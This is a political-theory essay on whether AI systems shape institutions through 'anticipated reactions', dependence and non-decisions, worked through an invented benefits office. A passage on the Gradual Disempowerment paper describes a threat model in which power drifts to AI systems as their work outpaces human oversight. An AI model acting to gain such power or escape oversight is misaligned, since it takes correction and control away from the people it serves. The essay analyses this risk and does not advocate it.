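# Anticipated reactions: can AI systems influence institutions without threat or intent?

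## Anticipated reactions and non-decisions: what the two ideas say

"Anticipated reactions" is a political science term for influence that leaves almost no trace. One party foresees how another would respond to a step and drops or changes it in advance, so the other party never has to respond and may never learn that the step was considered. Carl Friedrich (1937) formulated the idea as a rule in *Constitutional Government and Politics*. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) set out a related idea, the "non-decision", which covers grievances and proposals that never become public issues. Both ideas come from the study of ministries, parliaments and small towns, where everyone involved was a person. A newer question is whether they also describe an institution that relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) system and arranges its affairs so that the system keeps working.

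In an invented example, a city benefits office rents an AI system from a company to sort the several thousand claims it receives each month. Routine claims go to a clerk for same-day approval, and the rest go into a slower queue for a caseworker. In the first months the system misreads many claims because the form lets people describe their household in their own words, so the office replaces the open question with tick-boxes. Clerks start retyping addresses in the format the system handles best, and caseworkers move their home visits to the afternoon because the sorted list arrives at noon. The last change is harder to see. Several caseworkers think that anyone placed in the slow queue should get a written reason specific to their case, but everyone in the office knows that the system produces only a category and a score, and nobody ever drafts a rule requiring one.

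The office changed its data (the form), its work (the routines) and its rules (the one it never drafted) because it expected the system to work badly otherwise. Nobody at the company asked for these changes, and the system didn't demand them. Changes of this kind are advance adjustments.

Recent writing on AI tends to assume that anticipated reactions happen. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) states that organisations rewrite rules, procedures and policies in response to the AI systems they deploy. Its examples include insurers who set car premiums from monitored driving, and institutions that keep revising their policies on AI-written student work. In most of these cases, people are responding to what a technology has already done to them rather than acting to avoid something they expect it to do. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*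 (2026) discusses a closer case, a welfare agency that builds AI outputs into its work. The paper argues that those outputs can become "practical conditions of possibility", so that need turns into a predicted cost and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. This argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often agencies change their own rules as a result.

### Friedrich's rule

Friedrich wrote that influence is hard to detect because most of it changes what people do without any outward appearance of change, and apparent consent hides any constraint involved. He thought Parliament's influence on the conduct of government was as hard to document as a courtesan's influence on a king.

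Friedrich's main example came from the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, one of its permanent officials, was asked how much English public opinion influenced foreign policy. He replied in private that he knew of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela in which the Foreign Office had to change its policy, implying that public opinion had very little influence. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked a routine part of his own work. Almost daily, the officials who made policy discussed how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves. They usually judged correctly and so seldom had to change course, which is why Crowe could remember so few cases.

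A second example is the Foreign Office's hesitation, before war broke out in 1914, to make clear what Britain would do. Raymond Poincaré, the French president, was among those who later counted this hesitation as a major cause of the war. Friedrich traced it to the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, who feared the reaction of the Liberal public. Grey believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight Germany alongside France and Russia. Crowe bitterly opposed Grey's policy. Friedrich wrote that considered opinion had since come to agree with Crowe that the policy was an error, but also with Grey that the announcement would have brought the cabinet down. The public had influenced the government, with terrible results, through a reaction that never took place. The public did not have to intend this result, as long as Grey could predict its response.

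The rule Friedrich drew from this is narrower than its name suggests. It applies to any political context that shows "one or more instances in which a previous decision or action is reversed". He wrote that such a context is "likely to be permeated by the influence of the individual or the group" to whom an observer can trace that reversal.

As worded, this is a rule of inference. An observer who finds a reversal and works out who caused it may conclude that the same party probably shapes many other decisions in that setting where nothing visible happened. Anyone can claim that an institution secretly defers to some group if the lack of visible conflict counts as proof, so Friedrich asks for at least one occasion on which the institution failed to defer and the group's reaction forced it to change course.

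Reversals happen when anticipation goes wrong, so their number is a poor measure of influence. A single reversal in a whole career, as in Crowe's case, is compatible with deference every working day. A record with no reversals is ambiguous, because the officials may be anticipating perfectly or ignoring a group that could do nothing to them.

Scholars of city politics later disagreed over a record like this. In New Haven, Connecticut, a citizens' commission on urban renewal never objected to the proposals of the mayor, Richard Lee. Robert Dahl, whose *Who Governs?* (1961) was the leading study of the city, took this as one sign among others that the commission was weak. His critics replied that it might be so strong that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. The lack of objections was consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them required other evidence. In *Nondecisions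 and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, sided with Dahl and cited the commission's local reputation for being under the mayor's control.

The test also has weaknesses. One reversal shows that a group could force a change on one subject. To justify the word "permeated", Friedrich also needed a reason to think that officials kept the group in mind on other subjects. He took that reason from his picture of daily deliberation at the Foreign Office, not from the Venezuela affair. His 1914 case does not pass the test, because Grey never made the announcement, the cabinet never fell, and there was nothing to reverse. The case rests on a judgement about what would have happened, which is weaker evidence but often the only kind available.

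Applying any of this to an AI system stretches it. Friedrich based his rule on several axioms about power. The first holds that power presupposes two or more human beings, ordinarily a group pursuing common objectives, and the second that power is a certain kind of human relationship. Since he treated influence as a form of power, both restrictions apply to the rule, whose wording also refers to an "individual" or a "group" behind the reversal. He wrote that a house, a love affair or an idea is not power in itself, but can become an instrument for a person who seeks power and finds others who value it enough to obey. On that reading, the claim-sorting system is something through which one set of people might influence another, and the influencer still has to be sought among people.

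*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) rejects that reading. It argues that certain advanced AI systems are no longer only instruments of existing institutions and have become "de facto centers of power" that shape information and coordinate behaviour. This is a proposal about how law and policy should classify such systems. The proposal may be a good one, but Friedrich's axioms don't support it, and anyone who applies his rule to AI should say that they are extending it.

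Friedrich thought that students of politics had an advantage over physicists because they are human and can use what he called "common human sympathy" to understand why people act as they do. Foreign Office officials could use the same sympathy to guess the mood of Parliament. It is much less help to a benefits manager guessing how a sorting system will handle a new form. She has last month's errors, the company's documentation and perhaps a trial run, so wrong guesses are probably more common.

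Friedrich kept returning to the subject, and in 1963 he gave influence and the rule of anticipated reactions their own chapter in *Man and His Government*.

### Power, influence and the non-decision

By then, a dispute over who ran American cities had made such definitions urgent. Elitists held that a small and usually wealthy group imposed its will, often covertly. Pluralists, including Dahl, studied actual decisions and found shifting coalitions. The year after Dahl's *Who Governs?* appeared, Bachrach and Baratz attacked its treatment of power in an article that Stone (2006) summarizes as offering a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. They supplied the vocabulary in a 1963 article. They complained that researchers were using "power" and "influence" almost interchangeably and neglecting force and authority altogether.

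They explained the differences with a sentry. An armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man halts. Whether the sentry exercised power depends on why. If the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun was irrelevant, and the result would have been the same without it. If a second man ignores the order, rushes the gate and dies, the sentry has used force, and in a sense has failed, because he did not get compliance. Power needs three things together:

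- A and B are in conflict over values or over a course of action.
- B complies with A's wishes.
- B complies because he fears that A will deprive him of something he values more than what he would gain by refusing.

The threat works only if B knows what A expects of him and believes A would follow through. On this account, power is a relation between two parties, not a possession of one of them, and it depends on how B ranks what he stands to lose.

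One person influences another, within a given scope, to the extent that the first causes the second to change course without an open or tacit threat of severe deprivation. Power involves such a threat, but Bachrach and Baratz admitted that the two are often hard to tell apart. An ambitious young man who gives in to his rich uncle's every wish may be in awe of wealth, which would be influence, or he may be afraid of being cut out of the will, which would be power. He may not know which it is himself. With authority, a person complies because the instruction is reasonable in terms of their own values, or because they trust that someone could give good reasons for it.

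Their short definition of influence is looser than the way they use the term. In their table of concepts, influence also involves a demand that the influenced person recognises and a conflict of values between the two parties. They say in a footnote that Marx did not "influence" Lenin, because Lenin already shared his values. By that stricter standard, a clerk who welcomes the new benefits form because she too wants claims to reach the right desk is not being influenced by anyone. Only the short definition might cover an AI system, since software that sorts claims issues no demands, but even that definition is about one person influencing another.

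In another footnote, Bachrach and Baratz warn against the opposite mistake of defining power too broadly. Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan had written that to have power is to be taken into account in the acts of others. Bachrach and Baratz objected that, taken strictly, this gives power to a farmer who sells a thousandth of one per cent of the wheat supply, because buyers take him into account too, if only minutely. Everyone would then have power, and the word would no longer distinguish anyone. The same warning applies to AI. An office takes its sorting system into account, but it also takes into account the width of its corridors, so this alone doesn't show that the system has power.

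Bachrach and Baratz cite Friedrich's rule but use it for nearly the opposite purpose. Friedrich used it to credit influence to a party that seemed to be doing nothing, while they use it to deny power to a party that seems to be winning. Suppose a president sends Congress only the bills he expects a majority to like, and Congress passes them all. His perfect record does not show that he has power over Congress, because he has limited his demands to what he expects it to accept. The two uses are consistent, since in both the party that anticipates the other's reaction is the one that changes its conduct. The president's case also shows that a high rate of compliance is not evidence of power until someone has checked who adapted to whom.

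They also named a corollary, the rule of misanticipated reactions. Someone grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants, and later learns that he misread the other's preferences, or that the other never meant to punish him for acting differently. His conduct changed because of his own false belief.

The non-decision concerns matters that never reach the point where anyone could comply or refuse. It occurs when dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations among groups and instruments of force, alone or together, effectively prevent certain grievances from becoming issues that call for a decision. Bachrach and Baratz called this tilt in a community's arrangements the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. A non-decision keeps a matter off the agenda altogether, so a council that debates a proposal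 and then rejects it or votes to postpone it has made an ordinary decision.

Their example is Springdale, the name that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman gave a small American town in a 1958 study. Its school administrators had basic grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few people in leading posts had a professional background. So they kept quiet. Bachrach and Baratz concede that this was a decision by the administrators, but nobody else had decided anything about the grievances. The administrators kept quiet because they realised that the town's leaders, by sustaining the mobilization of bias, could and often did exercise authority, power and influence against them, "even if indirectly and unconsciously".

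Those last words are the most suggestive in the article for AI, but it is easy to read too much into them. They mean that the beneficiaries need no plan, or even awareness, but the beneficiaries are still people. Springdale's leaders had values and interests, which the town's habits protected whether or not the leaders thought about it. Other theorists address in their definitions whether the word "power" can apply where there are no preferences to protect, and some say it cannot.

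Springdale offers a second example. A civic group, the Community Club, used to prod the village board into action. When supporters of a measure had gathered enough backing, the board gave way to head off a rival slate of candidates at the next election. Wolfinger points out that the board was responding to anticipated reactions. An observer can watch this pressure build and the board respond, whereas with the school administrators, an observer has to find the grievance first and then explain why nothing came of it. Critics, beginning with Merelman in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), have doubted that anyone can do this reliably.

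In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz changed their definition of a non-decision to a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger complained that, under this definition, a decision-maker would make a non-decision every time he won. The 1963 version better fits an institution that adapts to a machine because it doesn't require anyone to suppress a challenge, and nobody in the benefits office has suppressed anything.

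*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies these concepts to AI in a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI system. It begins with Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A's power over B is the extent to which A can get B to act in ways B otherwise would not. The "otherwise" becomes a baseline, T₀, for how events would unfold by default, and the "extent" becomes ε, the share of compliance. Bachrach and Baratz's control over the agenda becomes a reduction in what the person can guarantee for himself, one that occurs before anyone contests a particular choice. The model shows that the arithmetic works whatever sort of thing A is, but it does not address Friedrich's argument, whose premises are about human beings.

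### The benefits office in these terms

In the benefits office, managers, clerks and caseworkers anticipate errors, refusals, drops in quality and outages from the system. It may misread an open answer and send an urgent claim to the slow queue. It may return no result for a letter in a language it does not handle. Its sorting may get worse once the office adds a new type of claim, or it may go down on the day rents rise.

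None of these is a sanction in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. A sanction depends on someone choosing to respond to another person's conduct, whereas a misreading results from the form and the software. The office may fear a misreading as much as any penalty, but fearing a bad result is different from fearing that somebody will impose it, so the third condition of power is not met. It would be met, and the company would have power over the office, if a manager at the company said that support would end for any customer who kept the old form, and the office objected but gave in because it could not face losing the service.

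Influence in the looser sense is easier to find. The office changed course without being threatened, so whether the system influenced it depends on whether something other than a person can exert influence.

Nobody in the office proposed giving claimants written reasons. This may count as a non-decision, but only if two conditions hold. First, there must be a grievance. If no caseworker had ever wanted claimants to have reasons, the missing rule would be no more significant than any other rule the office lacks. Second, something must keep people from raising the grievance, such as a settled habit of proposing only what "the system can do". An observer would also have to rule out tight budgets, legal advice and indifference, since any of these would also keep written reasons off the agenda.

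Misanticipation is possible here. Suppose the company updated its software in the spring and the new version reads open answers well, but nobody told the office, so it keeps its tick-boxes. The office behaves exactly as it did in the winter, although the limitation it is working around no longer exists. Vendors revise AI products often, so an institution can easily go on adjusting to a version it no longer uses.

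To apply Friedrich's test, an observer would look for a reversal. For example, the office might restore the open question in June, after complaints from a claimants' group, and remove it again in July, after mis-sorted claims pile up. If the observer can trace the removal to the system's errors, and not to a councillor who disliked the wording, then by Friedrich's rule the system's limits probably shape other choices in the office that nobody has seen reversed. This inference is weaker than it was for the Foreign Office. A public that forces one retreat may well force another on a different subject, but trouble with free text is only one technical limit, and the observer can infer little from it about how the office decides who qualifies for help.

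The example of the president's bills has a parallel here too. Suppose clerks accept the system's sorting 98 per cent of the time. That might mean they defer to it, or it might equally mean the company studied which results clerks used to overturn and tuned the software until they stopped overturning them. In the second case, the clerks' foreseen reactions shaped the product.

A case like this raises three questions that are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence. The first is whether the office adjusts in advance at all. Old and new versions of the form would help to answer that, as would testimony about why the office changed it. The second is whose influence the change reflects, if anyone's. The same tick-boxes could reflect the influence of the system, the company that built it, the manager who bought it to save money, or nobody. The third is whether the adjustment amounts to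 leverage, meaning an effect on the office's decisions that persists when the office has reason to decide otherwise.

The last question is the most demanding, because an office can adjust a great deal for convenience alone. Suppose a court rules that claimants must be able to describe their circumstances in their own words. If the office restores the open question within a month and pays for the extra clerks, the switch to tick-boxes was a real adjustment but gave nobody leverage over the office. But if the office spends the next year asking the court for extensions because the sorting would break down, somebody or something does have leverage over it.

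## The case that dependence alone gives an AI system influence

An office that spends a year asking a court for extensions, because it cannot sort claims without its software, plainly needs that software. On one view, this need is all it takes for the system to influence the office. A defender of the view can build it up in four steps:

1. The office needs something that the system supplies and would struggle to get it elsewhere.
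2. The more one party needs what another supplies, and the harder it is to find a substitute, the further the supplier can move that party from what it would otherwise do.
3. This takes no threat and no intention. It is enough that certain choices would interrupt the supply.
4. A party that foresees the interruption will avoid those choices in advance, unless they matter more to it than the supply does.

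If all four claims hold, the system influences the office only through the office's own foresight. The claims about need and intention are the most open to doubt, but older writing on power, none of it about AI, offers support for both.

### Dependence as the source of power

Like Bachrach and Baratz, the sociologist Richard Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he derived power from dependence.

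In his scheme, B's dependence on A rises with B's stake in goals that A helps B to reach, and falls as those goals become easier to reach elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives counts too. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Emerson then set the two equal:

Pab = Dba

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). A's "power advantage" is A's power over B minus B's power over A. Nobody can calculate a figure from these equations alone, because Emerson specified only whether each factor raises or lowers dependence and left the way the factors combine to empirical research.

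Neither definition mentions a threat or an intention. Power here is a potential that exists even when nobody is using it. Emerson illustrated this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in nearby and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understood what was happening.

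The benefits office could drift in the same way. When it first rents the sorting system, it still employs the clerks who used to sort claims, and it could go back to sorting by hand within a week. Two years later those clerks have retired or moved to other jobs, and a third more claims arrive each month. The software hasn't changed, but the office now has more at stake and fewer alternatives. By the first equation, the system's power over the office has therefore grown, although nobody planned this.

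Emerson had some experimental support for the link between dependence and compliance. In two experiments, people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Both experiments involved people responding to other people, however, and the theory applies less well to software.

One difficulty is that Emerson tied the evidence of power to demands, and the sorting system makes none. He wrote that power can be observed only if A makes a demand that runs counter to B's wishes, and that any measure of power must refer to changes in B's conduct that A's demands bring about. A defender can reasonably answer that demands are how an observer detects power, not what power consists of, and that Friedrich's test, which looks for a reversal, offers another way to detect it. But the defender then gives up the clearest kind of evidence.

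Applying the equations to the system's dependence on the office raises a second difficulty. Emerson's actors are persons or groups with goals. The sorting system has no goals in the sense he meant, so it does not depend on the office, and the office therefore has no power over it. On a literal reading of the theory, the system has the whole power advantage, even though the office can switch it off at any time. The equations seem to work only between parties that both have goals.

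The same gap affects the remedies. Emerson listed four changes that restore balance. The weaker party can want less of what the other supplies or find another source. It can also give the stronger party a greater stake in the relation, such as by granting it status, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. The benefits office can try to reduce its need for sorting or look for another way to do it. Granting status and forming coalitions might work on the company, which wants customers, but they have no effect on its software.

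Dependence on software also affects a narrower range of choices than dependence on a person. Emerson did not limit power to one domain, and noted that someone who depends on another for love and respect may follow that person into crime. A person can use one kind of need to get something unrelated. A benefits office's need for sorted claims affects only the choices that would make the sorting fail, such as how it words the form or whether it adds a new type of claim, though there may be many of these.

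### Punishment that nobody intends

A better precedent for influence without a demand is "The Market as Prison", a 1982 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom that Ferguson and Rogers reprinted in *The Political Economy*. Lindblom asked how someone might design institutions that strongly resist change. His answer was to make any attempt at change trigger a punishment automatically, before anyone has considered whether the change is acceptable. He could find no such mechanism in schools, churches or families. Unions can strike, but only sparingly. He argued that markets, however, already punish attempts at change automatically.

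A government can command its own officials, but it can only induce businesses to invest and hire. A reform that lowers expected profits gives businesses less reason to do so, so investment and employment fall. Voters then turn against the party in power, and the officials who backed the reform lose their posts. Officials who expect this do not pursue the reform. In Lindblom's town, a chemical plant gave off a bad smell and irritated people's eyes, but the town and state governments were reluctant to act because the plant might move to another state.

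Some proposals do not even reach the legislative agenda. Lindblom thought worker participation in management would disturb business so much that he could hardly imagine it there. If workers want it and officials keep it off the agenda because it would disturb business, that is close to what Bachrach and Baratz call a non-decision. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the plainer example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which some voters might like but no party would really do.

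The essay's key claim for the dependence view is that "Punishment is not dependent on conspiracy or intention to punish." A businessman who cancels an expansion because he expects new regulations has punished the public, even if he was only looking after his firm and never thought about the public.

Lindblom allowed that reform was possible. Governments sometimes offset a burden with a tax benefit or a loan guarantee, and businesses learn to live with some changes. Businesses also exaggerate the harm, as when the car maker Chrysler blamed environmental rules for much of its financial trouble, a claim Lindblom thought was almost certainly wrong. An official who believes such a claim may misanticipate and give up a reform to avoid a punishment that would never have come.

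Something similar could happen in the benefits office. If the manager restores the open question on the form, mis-sorted claims start to pile up within weeks, and she has to explain the backlog to the council. As with a fall in investment, the change itself quickly causes the penalty, and the person penalized is the one who can reverse the change, which gives her a strong reason to keep the tick-boxes.

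The comparison fails because in Lindblom's account investors foresee a regulation and officials foresee how investors will respond, while in the office only the manager foresees anything. Lindblom's investors don't mean to punish anyone, but they want profits and dislike particular reforms, and those preferences explain why only some reforms are punished. His account gives good grounds for thinking that influence can occur without a demand or an intention to punish. But because his investors have interests, it leaves open whether influence can occur without those.

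### Ends that change to suit the means

In both of these accounts, the dependent party still knows what it would rather do. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a deeper change, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. People usually suppose that they do the opposite, choosing an end first and then looking for the means to reach it.

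Reverse adaptation would occur if the office later began to define an urgent claim as one that scores above 70, and to judge its work by the share of claims sorted before noon. Caseworkers who used to want written reasons for claimants might come to think a category and a score are enough. Introducing the tick-boxes was not itself reverse adaptation, because the office still wanted urgent claims to reach a caseworker quickly and changed only how it did this.

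Emerson noticed a similar process, which he called "cost reduction", in which the weaker party in a relation changes its values so that complying hurts less. This makes the relation more stable, but the dependence remains, since neither the weaker party's stake nor its alternatives need have changed.

Winner's idea also suggests how dependence could reinforce itself. Once an office judges its work by how many claims it sorts before noon, a caseworker who reads each letter looks like a poor substitute for the software, even if she is better at finding the people who need help. The alternatives have become worse by a standard that the office took from the system. The system's leverage also becomes harder to detect, because an office that has revised its aims may no longer see any reason to decide differently.

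A change of aims proves little by itself, though. The office's staff might have lost interest in written reasons because claimants said they preferred a phone call. To call the change reverse adaptation, an observer would need to know what the staff wanted before the system arrived and show that they gave it up because the system could not provide it.

### Power with nobody to blame

Suppose all of this happens in the benefits office, and nobody there has done anything unreasonable. Does anyone or anything then have power over the claimants? Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes, two theorists of power, disagree about a similar question in *Nobody to Shoot?*, which they wrote as a dialogue. The title comes from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for knocking down his home. The tractor driver tells him that the orders came from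 the bank, that the bank gets its orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

The two agree that power does not require intention. Lukes holds that people can have power they never use, and that its effects can be unintended or can come from a failure to act. But he does require an agent, individual or collective, who could have acted otherwise and made a difference, and whom others can therefore hold responsible. A landlord who turns away Black tenants has power in this sense, and so does an official who could address a housing shortage and does not. Someone whose circumstances leave no alternative lacks this power and only passes on the constraint.

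Hayward thinks this leaves out too much, and she uses housing in older American cities to show why. White middle-class families who moved to the suburbs in the twentieth century mostly wanted good services and low taxes. Their departure and the loss of industry eroded the cities' tax base just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the South and needed homes. Few people would blame a family for moving, but earlier policy had shaped those choices. From the start of its mortgage programme to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the loans on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2 per cent of those loans went to African Americans. The agency also gave white owners a financial interest in living in exclusive neighbourhoods, and that interest outlasted the policy.

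Hayward would describe a constraint in terms of power if it is significant, social in origin, unequal in its effects and possible to remedy, even if no responsible agent can be found. Zoning rules and the independence of suburban governments qualify because people made them and could change them.

Lukes replies that people can criticise or change a structure without calling it "power". He also worries that talk of structures helps powerful people escape blame. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, senior Pentagon officials said that constitutional limits had made them hesitate to send troops. A sheriff in Michigan, Warren Evans, ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests before sending food, water and a rescue team. Lukes takes the contrast to show that people disagree about where the structural limits on power lie, and that some of those limits consist partly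 of what officials believe.

Hayward accepts the danger but points to an opposite one. If only blameworthy agents have power, a defender of segregated suburbs can say that nothing is wrong with the segregation because nobody intended it. She separates blame from political responsibility. Many people can share political responsibility without being at fault, and it obliges them to work together to change the arrangements they help to sustain.

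The office has claimants whose circumstances fit none of the tick-boxes. On Lukes's approach, an observer would look to the manager who could restore the open question, or to the engineers who could improve the software. On Hayward's approach, the whole arrangement could count as power over those claimants, since people created it and could change it, and it burdens some claimants more than others. Her description fits the office better, because a search for a culprit would probably end with a manager who made a series of small, sensible changes. But Lukes's worry is also serious here, because "the system can't do it" is a convenient excuse when somebody could pay for a fix.

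Hayward's side of the dispute therefore leaves more room for the dependence view, but its support is limited. By structures, she means "codified and institutionalized human actions". In the office, these would include the form, the staffing budget and the daily routine, with the software as one component among them. She does not single out the software as the component with the power.

### When officials no longer need their clerks

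*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses dependence to explain why states serve their people. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight wars. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. The paper argues that this dependence may matter even more than elections, which are the more visible way citizens keep a government in line. Its main comparison is with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, so they need their citizens' taxes less and can give less weight to what citizens want.

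Governments also depend on the people who carry out their orders. If a government antagonises its soldiers and police too much, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can refuse an order, and civil servants have some discretion in how they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks weaken if AI systems take over this work, even if no AI system seeks power.

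Together with Friedrich's rule, their argument implies that administrators have fewer reactions to anticipate when software replaces staff. Suppose the benefits manager considers making claimants prove their address every month. If thirty clerks would have to enforce the rule at the counter, she can guess that some will complain to the union and others will quietly accept old documents from people they feel sorry for, so she drops the idea before mentioning it to anyone. If software checks the documents, she has no such reactions to foresee and mainly needs to know whether it can read them.

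The clerks have then lost an influence they may never have known they had. Because that influence worked by keeping proposals from being made, neither it nor its loss leaves a record. The manager now anticipates software failures, which depend on document formats and image quality, instead of the clerks' objections, which reflected, however imperfectly, what the rule would do to claimants.

This is not always a loss for the public. Clerks can obstruct good reforms as easily as bad ones, and managers may tolerate petty corruption to avoid a fight with staff. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI could have less low-level corruption and more efficient services.

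They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which dependence could grow before a system is in place. When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it, and firms have less reason to train them. In Emerson's terms, the alternatives shrink in advance. A town where nobody has learned to assess claims by hand in ten years cannot easily go back to doing so, even if it dislikes the software.

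The dependence view faces a difficulty because the state needed its clerks, but the clerks could also refuse. The state would also need an AI system that replaced them, but whether that system could refuse is uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases", and they list this among the reasons governments will want them. In that case, the influence that clerks lose passes to senior officials rather than to the software. Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that a great deal of power effectively passes to AI systems, because the systems' work becomes too fast and complex for people to oversee. They argue for either outcome from historical comparison and reasoning about incentives, which can make a shift plausible but don't show how large it is in any existing agency.

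### AI systems as actors

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems have become centres of power. By their test, something functions as an actor when others have to arrange their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Their examples include a bank that freezes an account after a fraud-detection system flags it, and drivers who change their route because a navigation system redirects them.

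They describe this as a claim about function and set aside questions of consciousness and moral status. Their precedent is the corporation. Courts and legislatures started treating companies as actors because it was practical, not because they thought companies had minds. People were already negotiating with companies, regulating them and working within limits the companies set.

The paper also explains how a system reaches this position. An organisation redesigns its procedures around the system's outputs, its staff become skilled at working with the system, and it buys other tools that assume the system will be there. When the system needs replacing, adapting the existing design is easier than rethinking the work from the beginning, so the old system shapes its successor. Once enough people and organisations have done this, the system becomes what Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call a "coordination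 hub", around which others must orient their strategies. This is close to the pure dependence view, since the system's standing comes from what others have built around it.

The test is too easy to pass. A traffic light passes it, because drivers arrange their behaviour around it, treat a red signal as calling for a response, and cannot easily get past it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that the AI systems they have in mind differ from traffic lights in other ways, and they list several, including built-in value judgements and workings that even the designers cannot fully interpret. But if those features make the difference, dependence alone is not enough for influence, and the dependence view needs a further premise about which systems it applies to.

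The paper also conflicts with the best precedent for the view, Lindblom's account of the market. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues deny that a market is an actor, because it emerges from what many participants do and has no bounded operations or decisions of its own, whereas an AI system has identifiable limits and produces specific outputs. That distinction may be sensible, but Lindblom's market constrains governments as thoroughly as any AI system constrains an office. Someone who accepts both accounts has to allow that others can adjust their plans to something that is not an actor. Showing that an office adjusts its plans to a sorting system therefore does not settle whether the system is an actor.

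One of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own examples is also an exception to their claim that others cannot easily override such systems. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students who could not sit their exams during the pandemic. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government abandoned it and went back to teachers' assessments. The algorithm was new, so schools had had little time to build anything around it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the case to show how fragile an AI system's legitimacy is, and they call it "entirely derivative" because it comes from the people who design and rely on the system. They also weaken the comparison with corporations by adding that a state or company that fails can explain itself and reform, whereas an AI system depends on people to do this for it.

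A defender of the dependence view still has to show that the influence is the system's own. The office depends on a supply of sorted claims, and Emerson's equation gives power to anyone or anything the office relies on to get them. That includes the software, the company that can alter or withdraw it, and the manager who decides each year whether to renew the contract. The office's need for sorted claims doesn't establish which of them has the influence. Farmers need rain just as badly, but no one supposes that the weather has power over them in the same sense as a landlord does.

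Evidence could narrow the choice. Suppose several offices with different managers and contracts all stop inviting claimants to send handwritten letters because the software misreads them, and the company neither chose this weakness nor knew about it. The common cause would then be the system's behavior, and it would be hard to say that the company or any one manager wanted the change. But the defender would still have to explain why a cause with no stake in the result should count as influencing the offices in the way that Parliament influenced the Foreign Office.

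## The case that a system which wants nothing has luck, not power

Institutions change their rules because they foresee rain. Councils refuse permission to build on flood plains, and sports leagues write clauses about abandoned matches. They do this before the rain falls, so the adjustment looks just like an anticipated reaction. Yet nobody thinks rain has political influence. Anyone who says a sorting system influences a benefits office, merely because the office plans around its failures, has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to rain.

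A defender of the dependence view might point out that the software reacts to what the office does, whereas rain falls on roofed and unroofed houses alike, but reacting to people is not enough to give something political influence. A river backs up behind a badly placed dam and floods the fields upstream, and engineers who foresee this move the dam, yet the river has no more political influence than the rain. A better reply is that people made the software, could change it, and earn money from it, but those facts are a reason to look for the influence among those people.

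One could also accept that rain is an actor. As Timaite and Castelle explain in *Agents without Agency* (2025), the sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer, a door closer and a mug. They object that this approach fails to deal with power and accountability, and cite the sociologist Monica Casper's warning that crediting things with agency can draw attention away from the people responsible. Latour's usage may suit other purposes, but here it removes the distinction at issue, between Parliament's effect on the Foreign Office and the rain's effect on builders.

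### Why preferences matter

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl defined power as getting B to do what B would not otherwise do, a definition that does not obviously exclude the weather. He illustrated it with two people who give orders to traffic. A man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, and they all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he sends them left or right at a junction where most would have gone straight on.

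Dahl put a number on the difference. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response when A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 per cent if his teacher threatens to fail him. Dahl would measure the teacher's power over the student's reading as the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. This measure doesn't depend on what the person exercising power intends. Dahl imagined a father whose request to mow the lawn always makes his son go swimming, and he was willing to call this a curious kind of negative power.

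If power doesn't require intention, Dahl's formula excludes rain only because he limited it to relations among people. His actors could be individuals, groups, offices, governments or "other human aggregates". He explained that people alone would keep him busy enough, and that the social theory he knew was interesting only when it dealt with them. These reasons are matters of convenience and don't show that software cannot have power, but a defender who extends the formula to a sorting system has no principled reason to exclude the weather.

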